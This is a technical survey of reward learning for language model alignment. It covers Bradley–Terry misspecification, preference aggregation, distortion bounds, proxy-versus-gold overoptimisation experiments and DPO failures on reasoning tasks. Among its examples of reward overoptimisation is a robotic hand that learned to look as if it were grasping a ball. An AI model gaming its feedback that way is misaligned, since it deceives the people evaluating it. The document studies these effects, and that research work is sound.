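One person's preferences can form a cycle. Raheja and Pochhi explain that different qualities may decide different comparisons, so someone might pick A over B for accuracy, B over C for tone and C over A for brevity.

Preference cycles can also arise when every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, which is a Condorcet cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the chance of such a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as annotators are added, but this can't be true of every population. Annotators who all agree never produce a cycle, and with three responses and purely random rankings the chance levels off at about 9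 per cent. The result is therefore little evidence of how common cycles are in real preference data.

Pooling also causes misspecification without cycles. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that if each type of person follows a Bradley–Terry model with its own rewards, the pooled preferences generally do not follow any single Bradley–Terry model. Because σ is curved, averaging people's choice probabilities gives a different result from averaging their rewards and then applying σ.

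Building on work by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, they also show that, on such data, the fitted rewards rank the responses by overall win rate, known in voting theory as the Borda count, if both responses in each comparison are drawn at random from the same distribution. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate equals its actual one. All responses face the same mix of opponents, so a higher predicted win rate always means a higher reward.

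The trouble is that a win rate depends on the opponents. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally large groups have these rewards:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

B has the highest average. The fit also puts B first if C makes up 2 per cent of the responses in the data and A and B share the rest equally, but it puts A first if C makes up 4 per cent. The preferences are the same in both cases, and the data are unlimited. A beats C 57 per cent of the time and B beats C 52 per cent of the time, so A's fitted score rises relative to B's as C becomes more common. A overtakes B when C reaches about 3.7 per cent, and A is still first when all three are equally common.

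In a second example, one group strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, 1 compared with 1.33 for the other two, but the fit ranks them first. The effect on a language model would be small, because medium summaries win only 50.3 per cent of comparisons with either alternative and the fitted rewards are therefore almost equal.

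Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people, who said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four possible answers ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers used each group's answers to estimate rewards for Republican-leaning, Democratic-leaning and other respondents. The third answer had the highest win rate, though no group liked it best, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared as an opponent changed which answer had the highest win rate. But the respondents described their own plans and never compared two answers as annotators do, so the survey can't show how often this reversal happens with chatbot responses.

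### How much average satisfaction pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put limits on the damage. In their model, each person has a utility u between 0 and 1 for each response and prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(k · (u(y₁) − u(y₂))). The constant k sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. (The paper calls it β, but it has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty.) The distortion of a training method is

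(highest average utility possible within the KL limit) / (average utility after training)

in the worst case over all populations, with unlimited comparisons. The KL limit is a cap on how far training may move the language model from the reference model. A distortion of 2 means that training can deliver as little as half the average utility that was available.

If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

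(k / 2) · (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

when there are many possible responses. For large k, this is about k/2. If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1 per cent of the time, k is 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

The proof uses a population in which the comparisons contain no information. With k = 4.6, suppose 2.3 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response. Everyone else gets 0 from A and 0.01 from each of the others. The first group chooses A almost every time, while the much larger second group chooses the alternative only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. A's average utility is 2.3 times that of any other response, but no method can identify A from the comparisons, and with many responses a guess will almost always be wrong.

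Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning from human feedback, which uses win rates directly instead of fitting rewards, achieves this limit. RLHF and DPO do worse. Without a KL constraint, their distortion can reach at least about k when k is large, twice the unavoidable amount, but it never exceeds the square of the formula above, which is 5.5 when k is 4.6.

With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially in k. The construction has three responses, A, B and C. With k = 4.6, suppose 96 per cent of people have utilities of 0.22 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, and the other 4 per cent want only B. In direct comparisons, people would choose A over B 70 per cent of the time. But suppose C appears in the data 150 times as often as A or B. The rewards of A and B then depend almost entirely on how often each beats C, which is 4.6 per cent of the time for A and 4.9 per cent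 for B, so B gets the higher reward. If the reference model almost never writes C, the KL limit prevents training from making C common, which leaves a choice between A and B. RLHF chooses B, whose average utility is 0.04, over A, whose average utility is 0.21.

This example needs a large mismatch between the responses that annotators see and those that the reference model writes. Developers often have annotators compare the reference model's own responses, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be in that case. They also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

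Distortion may be much lower with real preferences than in these constructions. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people to simulate one comparison per person, in which the higher-rated coffee always won. The worst-case limit on distortion is infinite under these conditions, but Nash learning with a single policy for everyone had an average distortion of 1.28 for whichever of six overlapping groups did worst. Serving the four coffees at random did better on this measure, at 1.12, because the single policy raised average satisfaction overall but lowered it for several groups. The paper did not test RLHF or DPO, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among texts.

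The distortion results also assume that the goal is to maximise average utility and that utility can be compared between people. Someone who thinks every person's choice should count equally, however strongly they feel, may not mind if a response with a higher win rate has lower average utility. Even on that view, it's hard to defend a ranking that changes when an irrelevant third response appears more often.

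Shirali and colleagues prove that no number of comparisons from anonymous annotators is enough to recover the average reward. Knowing who made which choice can help. If each comparison comes with another by the same person, they can approximately correct the DPO loss. If every type of person labels every pair, an exactly correct loss exists, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no correct loss of this kind can use the others. To use all the data, a developer would have to train separate reward models for different types of people.

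### When the language model cannot express the reward

DPO can be misspecified even when people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Rafailov and colleagues' guarantee that DPO can represent any Bradley–Terry reward assumes that the language model can assign any probabilities to its responses. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the implicit reward closest to the true one among those the language model can express, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

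Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The language model has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Raising A's probability relative to C's therefore lowers B's relative to C's by the same factor. The model starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely. The implicit margins are βθ for A over C and −βθ for B over C.

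If almost all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO matches that pair's true margin of 1 by setting βθ = 1. This gives B a margin of −1 over C, when the true margin is 2, and it puts A above B. With β = 10, the probabilities are:

| | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons A–C | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 0.97 |
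| RLHF with the correct rewards | 31.6% | 35.1% | 33.3% | 1.02 |

Here, DPO makes the best response less likely and the language model worse than before training, even though every label comes from the correct Bradley–Terry model and the supply of labels is unlimited. With equal numbers of each comparison, DPO correctly ranks B above A, but the order reverses once comparisons between A and C are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the others.

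RLHF avoids the reversal because it learns the rewards before it changes the language model. A separate reward model that can give each response its own score would learn 1, 2 and 0 from the same data, as long as some comparisons involve B. RLHF then trains the language model to be the best that the single parameter allows. This can't lower the average reward, since the unchanged language model is always one of the options.

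A more flexible language model would solve this problem, but no language model or reward model, however flexible, can match a cycle of preferences with differences between rewards. A separate reward model could also be too inflexible to express the true reward. Pukdee and colleagues' theorem covers that case, and the result would again depend on which pairs the annotators compared.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. These numbers can absorb only the part of the reward that the language model can't express. In the example, the rewards 1, 2 and 0 are the sum of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the language model can express, and 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which it can't. Once the added numbers absorb the second part, DPO sets βθ to −0.5, close to the RLHF solution, whichever pairs are most common.

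An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 25.4 per cent on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question, before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1 with DPO and 39.3 with AuxDPO. This large gain doesn't show that inexpressible rewards were the main cause of DPO's low score, because IPO, which doesn't address that problem, scored 31.7. The theory also assumes a strong KL penalty, which keeps the language model near its starting point, and the reversal occurs in a model with a single parameter. It remains unclear how often a model with billions of parameters reverses a preference for this reason.

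### Why a wrong model may still rank well

The main defence of the Bradley–Terry model, made by Sun and colleagues, is that a reward model often needs only to put responses in the right order, which any increasing function of the true reward does. In the earlier example without a cycle, where people prefer A to C 75 per cent of the time, the best fit with equal data on each pair ranks A, B and C correctly, even though its predictions for the three pairs (66, 66 and 79 per cent) are all wrong.

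In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight large datasets, including chess, tennis and Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different language models. They fitted ratings to half of each dataset and checked whether extra information from that half improved predictions on the other half. It did in all eight datasets, by more than chance could plausibly explain, which shouldn't happen if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

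They then compared several methods at predicting the next result. The Elo system, which adjusts two players' Bradley–Terry ratings after each game, matched or beat more flexible methods on most datasets. On tennis matches, its average loss was 0.624, against 0.682 for a method that estimates each pair's win rate separately. On Chatbot Arena, their losses were 0.661 and 0.662. That dataset has about 1.5 million comparisons, which makes even a small departure from the Bradley–Terry model easy to detect, and the departure found there made little difference to the predictions.

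Tang and colleagues explain the result by splitting the loss into the error of the best possible Bradley–Terry fit and the error from learning the ratings from limited data. Flexible methods reduce the first but increase the second. Tennis players averaged about 50 matches each, too few to estimate separate win rates for every pair of opponents. In the card game Hearthstone, with 27 types of deck and over 4,600 games for each, a method that allows cycles had a lower loss than Elo (0.685 against 0.690). Preference data for language models are sparser than the tennis data, which favours the simple model. But a reward model computes its scores from text with a large network, so the comparison with a table of ratings is only a rough guide.

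For ranking, Tang and colleagues give a more exact condition. Strong stochastic transitivity means that whenever A ranks above B, A beats every opponent at least as often as B does. If this holds and all pairs are equally likely to be compared, the Bradley–Terry fit recovers the correct order in the limit of unlimited data, even when its probabilities are wrong, because it ranks by average win rate.

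The fit can contradict majority preferences even when those preferences are transitive. Suppose people prefer A to B and A to C 51 per cent of the time, and B to C 99 per cent of the time. A beats both alternatives, but its average win rate is 51 per cent and B's is 74 per cent, so the fit puts B first. This particular mistake would do little harm, since people are almost evenly divided between A and B.

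Uneven pairing can cause a worse mistake even under strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose people prefer response A to B 60 per cent of the time and, in every other pair among A, B, C and D, prefer the earlier letter 70 per cent of the time. If all pairs are compared equally often, the fit gives the correct order, A, B, C, D. If annotators compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D, the fit adds the margin between B and C to the margin between C and D. B then scores 1.69 above D, while A scores only 0.85 above D. The fit therefore ranks B first and predicts that people prefer A to B 30 per cent of the time, instead of the true 60 per cent. An error at the top matters more than one between C and D, because training a language model against the reward pushes it towards the highest-ranked responses.

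The choice of comparisons seems to matter in real data too. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts, with another reward model supplying the correct answers. They also measured how well each dataset's comparisons determine the reward differences that matter in the test. The two safety datasets scored lowest on this measure, and their reward models were right 74 and 75 per cent of the time. A dataset of Reddit replies scored highest, and its reward model was right 78 per cent of the time, although the dataset had the smallest margins. UltraFeedback had the largest margins and the second-highest score, and its reward model was right 82 per cent of the time. With only four datasets, which also differ in subject and style, the effect of the pairing is hard to separate from the effects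 of other differences.

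## Controlled experiments in which the true reward is known

Pukdee and colleagues used a standard design when they had a separate reward model supply the correct answers for their tests. In this design, a fixed "gold" reward model stands in for human preference. Researchers use it to label pairs of responses, train a second reward model (the proxy) on those labels, and then compare the proxy's scores with the gold ones. The gold model lets them directly calculate the true reward of any new response, which they can't do with human preferences.

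### Why researchers replace people with a model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for later work. They used a gold reward model in place of human labellers because human labels would have been expensive. The effects of interest are small, and fitting a curve requires many measurements, each of which takes many labels. The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation.

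In this design, a proxy's mistakes can't come from wrong labels, disagreement between annotators or cyclic preferences, because all the preferences come from one set of scores. The remaining explanations are the limited number of comparisons, the training procedure and the limitations of the network. Because the design excludes inconsistent preferences, it can't measure how much harm misspecification does.

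### The gold reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxies using PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the researcher keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking from 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of 5.9 and a d of 2.4.

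In both cases, the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. These formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

PPO: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls to zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold rewards peaked higher and at a larger d.

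Gao and colleagues expected misgeneralisation to be the main cause of the fall in gold reward, though they did not test this separately. On this explanation, a high proxy score becomes a poorer guide to the gold score as optimisation moves the responses away from the training data. Inflated margins alone can't explain the fall, since best-of-n depends only on how the proxy ranks the responses. Simple random error isn't enough either, because if the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed, the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy reward, only more slowly.

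In one experiment, training a proxy for four passes over the same data instead of one left the gold score unchanged, whereas one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, saw overfitting after one or two passes. Their labels were noisy, which may explain the difference, because a proxy trained repeatedly on a wrong label can memorise it.

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold scores. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, although a quadratic curve in d fit about as well as the formula.

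### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded each proxy's highest average gold reward under best-of-n, with n up to 8,192.

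This peak rose linearly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57.1 per cent for a linear fit in M. A linear fit in log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Enlarging the dataset from M = 1,000 to M = 1,000,000 raises √(log M) by only 41 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues also proved an upper limit of the same form. In their simplified model, each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation s, and a fraction p of all responses is suitable for any given prompt. If training may move the language model by at most a KL divergence of K, the average gold reward can't rise by more than

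s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

This limit holds however the developer uses the comparisons, so replacing the Bradley–Terry loss would not raise it. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), loosening the KL constraint can't raise it either. But the theorem assumes that a comparison gives no information about any other response, while a real reward model learns features that many responses share. The experiments, which tested on new prompts, are therefore the better evidence.

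The growth was also slow when the labels were noisy. Aouad and colleagues sampled a second set of labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6 per cent of the labels, and √(log M) still accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation. They have not yet tested the rule on human preferences or by training a language model against the proxies.

### New prompts and new writers

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, used the design to find out where proxies fail. (A different team proposed the energy-based model.) They chose ArmoRM as their gold model because earlier work had found it robust to various biases. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, where each prompt comes with four responses from a pool of 17 language models. For 51,200 prompts, they picked two of the four responses at random and had ArmoRM label the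 better one. They trained reward models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families on these pairs.

They then built four test sets. The first contains the two unused responses to each training prompt, so both the prompts and the models that wrote the responses also appear in the training data. The second has new prompts but responses from the same models. The third has the training prompts with responses from four new models, all small chat models such as Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-Instruct. In the fourth, both the prompts and the models are new.

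The first set has one pair per prompt, so Hong and colleagues report plain accuracy. The others have four responses per prompt, and the measure is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that the proxy orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. With the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, the results were:

| Reward model | Both familiar (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New writers (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
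| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 81.3% | 0.616 | 0.512 | 0.507 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 84.2% | 0.684 | 0.560 | 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 84.8% | 0.679 | 0.620 | 0.609 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 85.0% | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.587 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.705 means that 85.3 per cent of pairs are in the right order. The larger Qwen model ordered 85.0, 85.3, 79.6 and 79.4 per cent of pairs correctly on the four sets. None of the four models lost more than one percentage point on new prompts, but all of them lost between four and six on new writers.

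Hong and colleagues conclude that reward models are vulnerable to unfamiliar styles of response, but part of the drop may instead reflect smaller differences in quality between the new responses. The original 17 models used to write responses range from GPT-4 to Alpaca-7B, so many of their responses differ greatly in quality. The four new models are closer in size and probably in quality, which would make their responses harder to rank even for a proxy trained on their style.

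### Stretched hidden states

Hong and colleagues trace the problem to how a reward model produces large margins. The reward is the weighted sum introduced earlier, with w as the output weights and h as the features, which they call the hidden state. It splits into two lengths and an angle:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) = ‖w‖ · ‖h(x, y)‖ · cos ψ

Here ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the two vectors and ψ is the angle between them. The margin has the same form:

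margin = ‖w‖ · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ · cos φ

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses and φ is the angle between w and their difference.

The loss always favours a larger margin, and there are three ways to get one: longer weights, hidden states that are further apart, or a better angle. The weights start with a length of about 1 and stayed close to it in every model Hong and colleagues trained. They explain this with the size of the update to w, which is

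σ(−margin) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

The second factor is small early in training because the hidden states are close together, and the first is small later because the margin is large. A simpler reason, which may matter as much, is that training was too short and the learning rate too low for the weights to change much in length. One pass over the data takes only 400 updates of 128 comparisons each, and the 3-billion-parameter models used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶.

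Training must therefore increase the margins mainly through the hidden states. In both 3-billion-parameter models, the average distance between the two hidden states grew throughout training. The distance also varied more between pairs, and some pairs ended up much further apart than the rest. Hong and colleagues argue that this makes the lengths of the hidden states vary too much, and that this variation is the main reason reward models do badly on unfamiliar data. They call the problem over-optimisation, but they define it by the reward model's accuracy on new data, so it is closer to overfitting and misgeneralisation.

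### The sum-to-zero penalty

Their remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss:

Bradley–Terry loss + λ · (average reward in the batch)²

The batch is the group of comparisons in one update, and the average covers both preferred and rejected responses. The main experiments used λ = 0.001.

With the penalty, the lengths of the hidden states varied less and stayed in a similar range on all four test sets. The rankings improved only slightly. The larger Qwen model reached 85.4 per cent on the first set and τ values of 0.720, 0.599 and 0.611 on the others. Across all four models, τ rose by between 0.001 and 0.024, so at most about one more pair in a hundred was in the right order.

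Hong and colleagues next trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against the two versions of the larger Qwen reward model. They used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares the reward of each response with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. The gold reward rose throughout training with the penalised reward model, but levelled off in the second half with the ordinary one.

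In the last experiments, which had no gold model, Hong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on Skywork, a public set of about 80,000 comparisons. They tested it on RM-Bench, which has three kinds of response pairs. The better response has the more appealing style in easy pairs, the styles match in normal pairs, and the worse response has the more appealing style in hard pairs.

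| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The paper's headline gain of more than 5 per cent is on the hard pairs. Overall accuracy did not change, because the penalised models lost about as much on the easy pairs as they gained on the hard ones. This suggests that they relied less on style, which misleads in the hard pairs but is a useful guide in the easy ones. The change may still be worthwhile, because Hong and colleagues cite a finding by RM-Bench's creators that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a language model performs after training, while accuracy on easy pairs predicts almost nothing. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the model without the penalty was a published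 one trained by another team.

They then trained a language model against the version with λ = 0.001 and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Language model | Average length | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained with the penalised reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

After reinforcement learning, the answers were 40 per cent shorter. This is a much stronger result than the gain in win rate, which was reported as 7 per cent relative to the ordinary reward model's and amounts to 0.61 percentage points.

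### Does the penalty's success prove the cause?

The penalty does not directly limit the large reward margins that Hong and colleagues blame. If one response in a pair has a reward of 50 and the other −50, their average is zero and so is the penalty, although the margin is 100. Differentiating the formula shows that the penalty pushes every reward in the batch equally, so it does not directly change the margins. The paper gives a different derivative, proportional to each response's own reward. That would be correct for a penalty on the average squared reward, which does restrain large margins. If the code follows the printed formula, the improvement must come from some indirect effect on the network.

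Hong and colleagues also tried two losses that limit the benefit of a larger margin more directly. The first, a hinge loss, stops falling once the margin passes a set value. It had a higher τ than the ordinary loss in five of the twelve comparisons on unfamiliar data and a lower τ in the other seven. The second divides the margin by the combined size of the two rewards, so scaling up both rewards doesn't reduce the loss. It did worst of all the methods on every test set, for every model. If large margins were the main problem, both losses should have helped.

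One result fits their account better. They tested the extra loss term from Yuan and colleagues, which separately pushes the preferred reward up and the rejected reward down, so it should spread the hidden states further. Training with it did worse than training with the ordinary loss in all sixteen comparisons. But the term also pushes the reward of every preferred response above zero and that of every rejected response below zero, even when both responses to a prompt are good, and this could do harm by itself.

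Other teams have had less success with such penalties. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on 80,000 comparisons. It scored 72.25 per cent on the RewardBench benchmark without the sum-to-zero penalty and 72.23 per cent with it. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried a related penalty on reward models that judge answers about images, and scores generally fell as they increased its weight from 0 to 0.1. Their experiment is not a direct replication, because their penalty applies to each pair instead of the batch average and most of their weights were far larger than 0.001.

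Xie and colleagues start from the same formula for the update to w but conclude instead that some pairs count for too little. The update is proportional to the distance between the two hidden states, so a pair with similar hidden states has little influence on training even when the reward model ranks it wrongly. A correct program and a copy with one fatal bug can be such a pair. Their remedy is to divide each pair's loss by the distance between its hidden states, measured relative to a running average.

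This raised the RewardBench score from 72.25 to 73.57 per cent. Most of the gain was in reasoning, where accuracy rose from 75.4 to 80.7 per cent. The new reward model also picked responses with higher gold scores in a best-of-n test. Label smoothing, which gives every margin a finite target, lowered the RewardBench score to 69.95 per cent. These results suggest that the distance between hidden states is a plausible source of trouble, but that limiting its growth may not be enough.

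### When the items are players

*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, August 2026) shows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model overfitting in a simpler setting, where each item has a single strength and there is no text. Yamasaki keeps these strengths but replaces the logistic curve with one learned from the data. The curve only has to be non-decreasing and symmetric between the two items. The method alternates between fitting the strengths and fitting the curve.

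Yamasaki simulated between 25 and 400 players with known strengths and drew match results from a Cauchy curve, under which weak players beat strong ones more often than under a logistic curve. Each pair in the data had played 1, 5 or 25 matches. The test was to predict results for pairs left out of the training data.

The learned curve helped both when matches were scarce and when players and matches were plentiful. Yamasaki attributes the gain with scarce matches to severe overfitting by the ordinary model, whose estimated strengths could lie very far apart, and considers it unrelated to the shape of the curve. When players and matches were plentiful, the ordinary model had enough data, but its curve was wrong. This second gain disappeared in further simulations in which the logistic curve was correct.

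Results from real sports were similar. For English football and American baseball, the learned curve improved predictions when the training share was small. For professional tennis, where only 2,522 of 104,196 possible pairs had met, it helped over a wider range of training shares. The new method can also overfit, and Yamasaki used cross-validation to decide when to stop updating it.

These results concern rankings of players and teams. Like the Elo tests by Tang and colleagues, they are only a rough guide to reward models, which score every response with one shared network.

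### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model is a learned model with its own biases. If ArmoRM slightly overrates long answers, a proxy that copies this bias counts as accurate, and a training method that removes it appears harmful. Gao and colleagues call the gap between labels and what people actually want the main limitation of their work. They mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. An experiment with a gold model would miss that failure if the gold model also gave the behaviour a high score.

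The gold model and the proxy may also make the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for both, and Xie and colleagues trained their gold model on a full dataset and their proxies on 80,000 comparisons drawn from it. When optimisation exploits a weakness that both models share, the gold score rises as if the outputs had improved. Over-optimisation against real human preferences could therefore begin earlier than it does in these curves.

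Strong optimisation produces responses unlike those in the gold model's training data, so the gold score is least reliable as a measure of human preference at the far end of the curve, where the fall appears. The fall is real within the experiment, because the gold score is the true reward by definition, but human ratings would be needed to show whether people also like those responses less.

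## Training runs in which the preferred answer became less likely

Most of the gold-model experiments tested separate reward models. DPO has its own problem because its loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. Training can therefore lower the loss while making the preferred response less likely.

Suppose training lowers the preferred response's log-ratio, log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)), from 0 to −2 and the rejected response's from 0 to −6. With β = 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 0.4 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513, even though the preferred response is now 0.135 times as likely as before. The loss would be the same if the preferred log-ratio had risen to 2 and the rejected one had fallen to −2, making the preferred response 7.4 times as likely.

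Which of these happens depends on how the network links the two responses. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of their log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which a small change to the network's parameters raises each one fastest. A small DPO step on one pair changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to

‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻

The first term comes from raising the probability of the preferred response and the second from lowering the probability of the rejected one. When the responses are alike, the two gradients point in similar directions, and the second term can outweigh the first. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured g⁺ · g⁻ on test pairs from UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found it positive in 71.4 per cent of them. A positive value slows the rise in the preferred response's probability, but the probability falls only if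 the value exceeds ‖g⁺‖². In some of these pairs, the two responses are nearly identical. For example, both responses in one pair state that Dan got a Coke out of the cooler, and the preferred one adds that Dan is the protagonist.

### Reasoning models that DPO made worse

Yuan and colleagues saw the preferred answer become less likely while training models for mathematics, coding and logic. They built a dataset of 220,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect attempt at a problem that GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed to solve. They used reference solutions to determine which attempt was correct, so disagreement between annotators can't explain the result on these pairs. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on correct solutions, then trained it on these pairs plus 340,000 from UltraFeedback, using three methods.

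The three methods were DPO, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) and noise contrastive alignment (NCA). KTO trains on responses individually labelled good or bad, and pushes each response's implicit reward above or below a baseline to match its label. NCA treats implicit rewards as absolute scores and directly raises the preferred response's score.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Average of 12 tests | LeetCode | MATH | Multi-turn mathematics |
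|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.5 | 20.0 | 32.6 | 28.4 |
| After DPO | 44.5 | 8.3 | 28.3 | 32.4 |
| After KTO | 48.8 | 18.9 | 33.2 | 43.6 |
| After NCA | 48.1 | 14.4 | 34.2 | 38.7 |

DPO lowered eight of the twelve scores. Scores on the three single-turn coding tests fell by a total of 23.6 points, which accounts for almost all of the fall in the average because the changes on the other nine tests nearly cancel out. The DPO run with a 70-billion-parameter model failed altogether because the implicit rewards fell without bound. KTO and NCA raised that model's average from 57.1 to 58.4 and 59.0 respectively.

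Yuan and colleagues then tracked the implicit rewards during training of the 7-billion-parameter model. Under all three methods, the rejected responses' rewards fell and the margins grew. The preferred responses' rewards rose under KTO and NCA but dropped below zero under DPO. KTO ended with the highest rewards for preferred responses, followed by NCA and then DPO, which matched the order of their test averages. Yuan and colleagues concluded that DPO does badly on reasoning because the Bradley–Terry loss ignores the absolute level of the reward.

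A comparison of three methods is weak evidence for such a conclusion, because two unrelated rankings of three items match one time in six by chance. The methods also differ in other ways, and their ranking changes with model size. NCA scored higher than KTO with the 70-billion-parameter model.

Ignoring absolute reward probably doesn't matter for general human preferences. An ordinary request has many acceptable answers, so if one good answer becomes less likely, another can take its place. But a mathematics problem has far more wrong solutions than right ones, so probability taken from a right solution is more likely to go to a wrong one.

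### An absolute term for the reward model

From this finding about DPO, Yuan and colleagues derived a new loss for separate reward models. For their reasoning pairs, they added two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) − log σ(r(x, y⁺)) − log σ(−r(x, y⁻))

The new terms push the correct response's reward above zero and the incorrect response's below it, so zero becomes the boundary between right and wrong for every problem. Rewards of 3 and 1 have the same margin as rewards of 1 and −1, so both pairs have a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.127. The new terms total 1.36 for the first pair and 0.63 for the second.

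The reward model was trained with both parts of the loss and with each part alone. In the run with both parts, only the Bradley–Terry loss was applied to UltraFeedback and safety pairs.

| Loss | RewardBench average | RewardBench reasoning | RewardBench hard chat | AutoJ overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 82.4 | 87.0 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| Bradley–Terry alone | 78.3 | 77.5 | 59.9 | 65.0 |
| Absolute terms alone | 80.8 | 84.2 | 58.5 | 65.6 |

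Most of the gain on RewardBench came from the reasoning category, where the added terms raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points. There was no such gain on AutoJ, which measures agreement with human judgements, and the three versions scored within 0.3 points of each other on MT-Bench.

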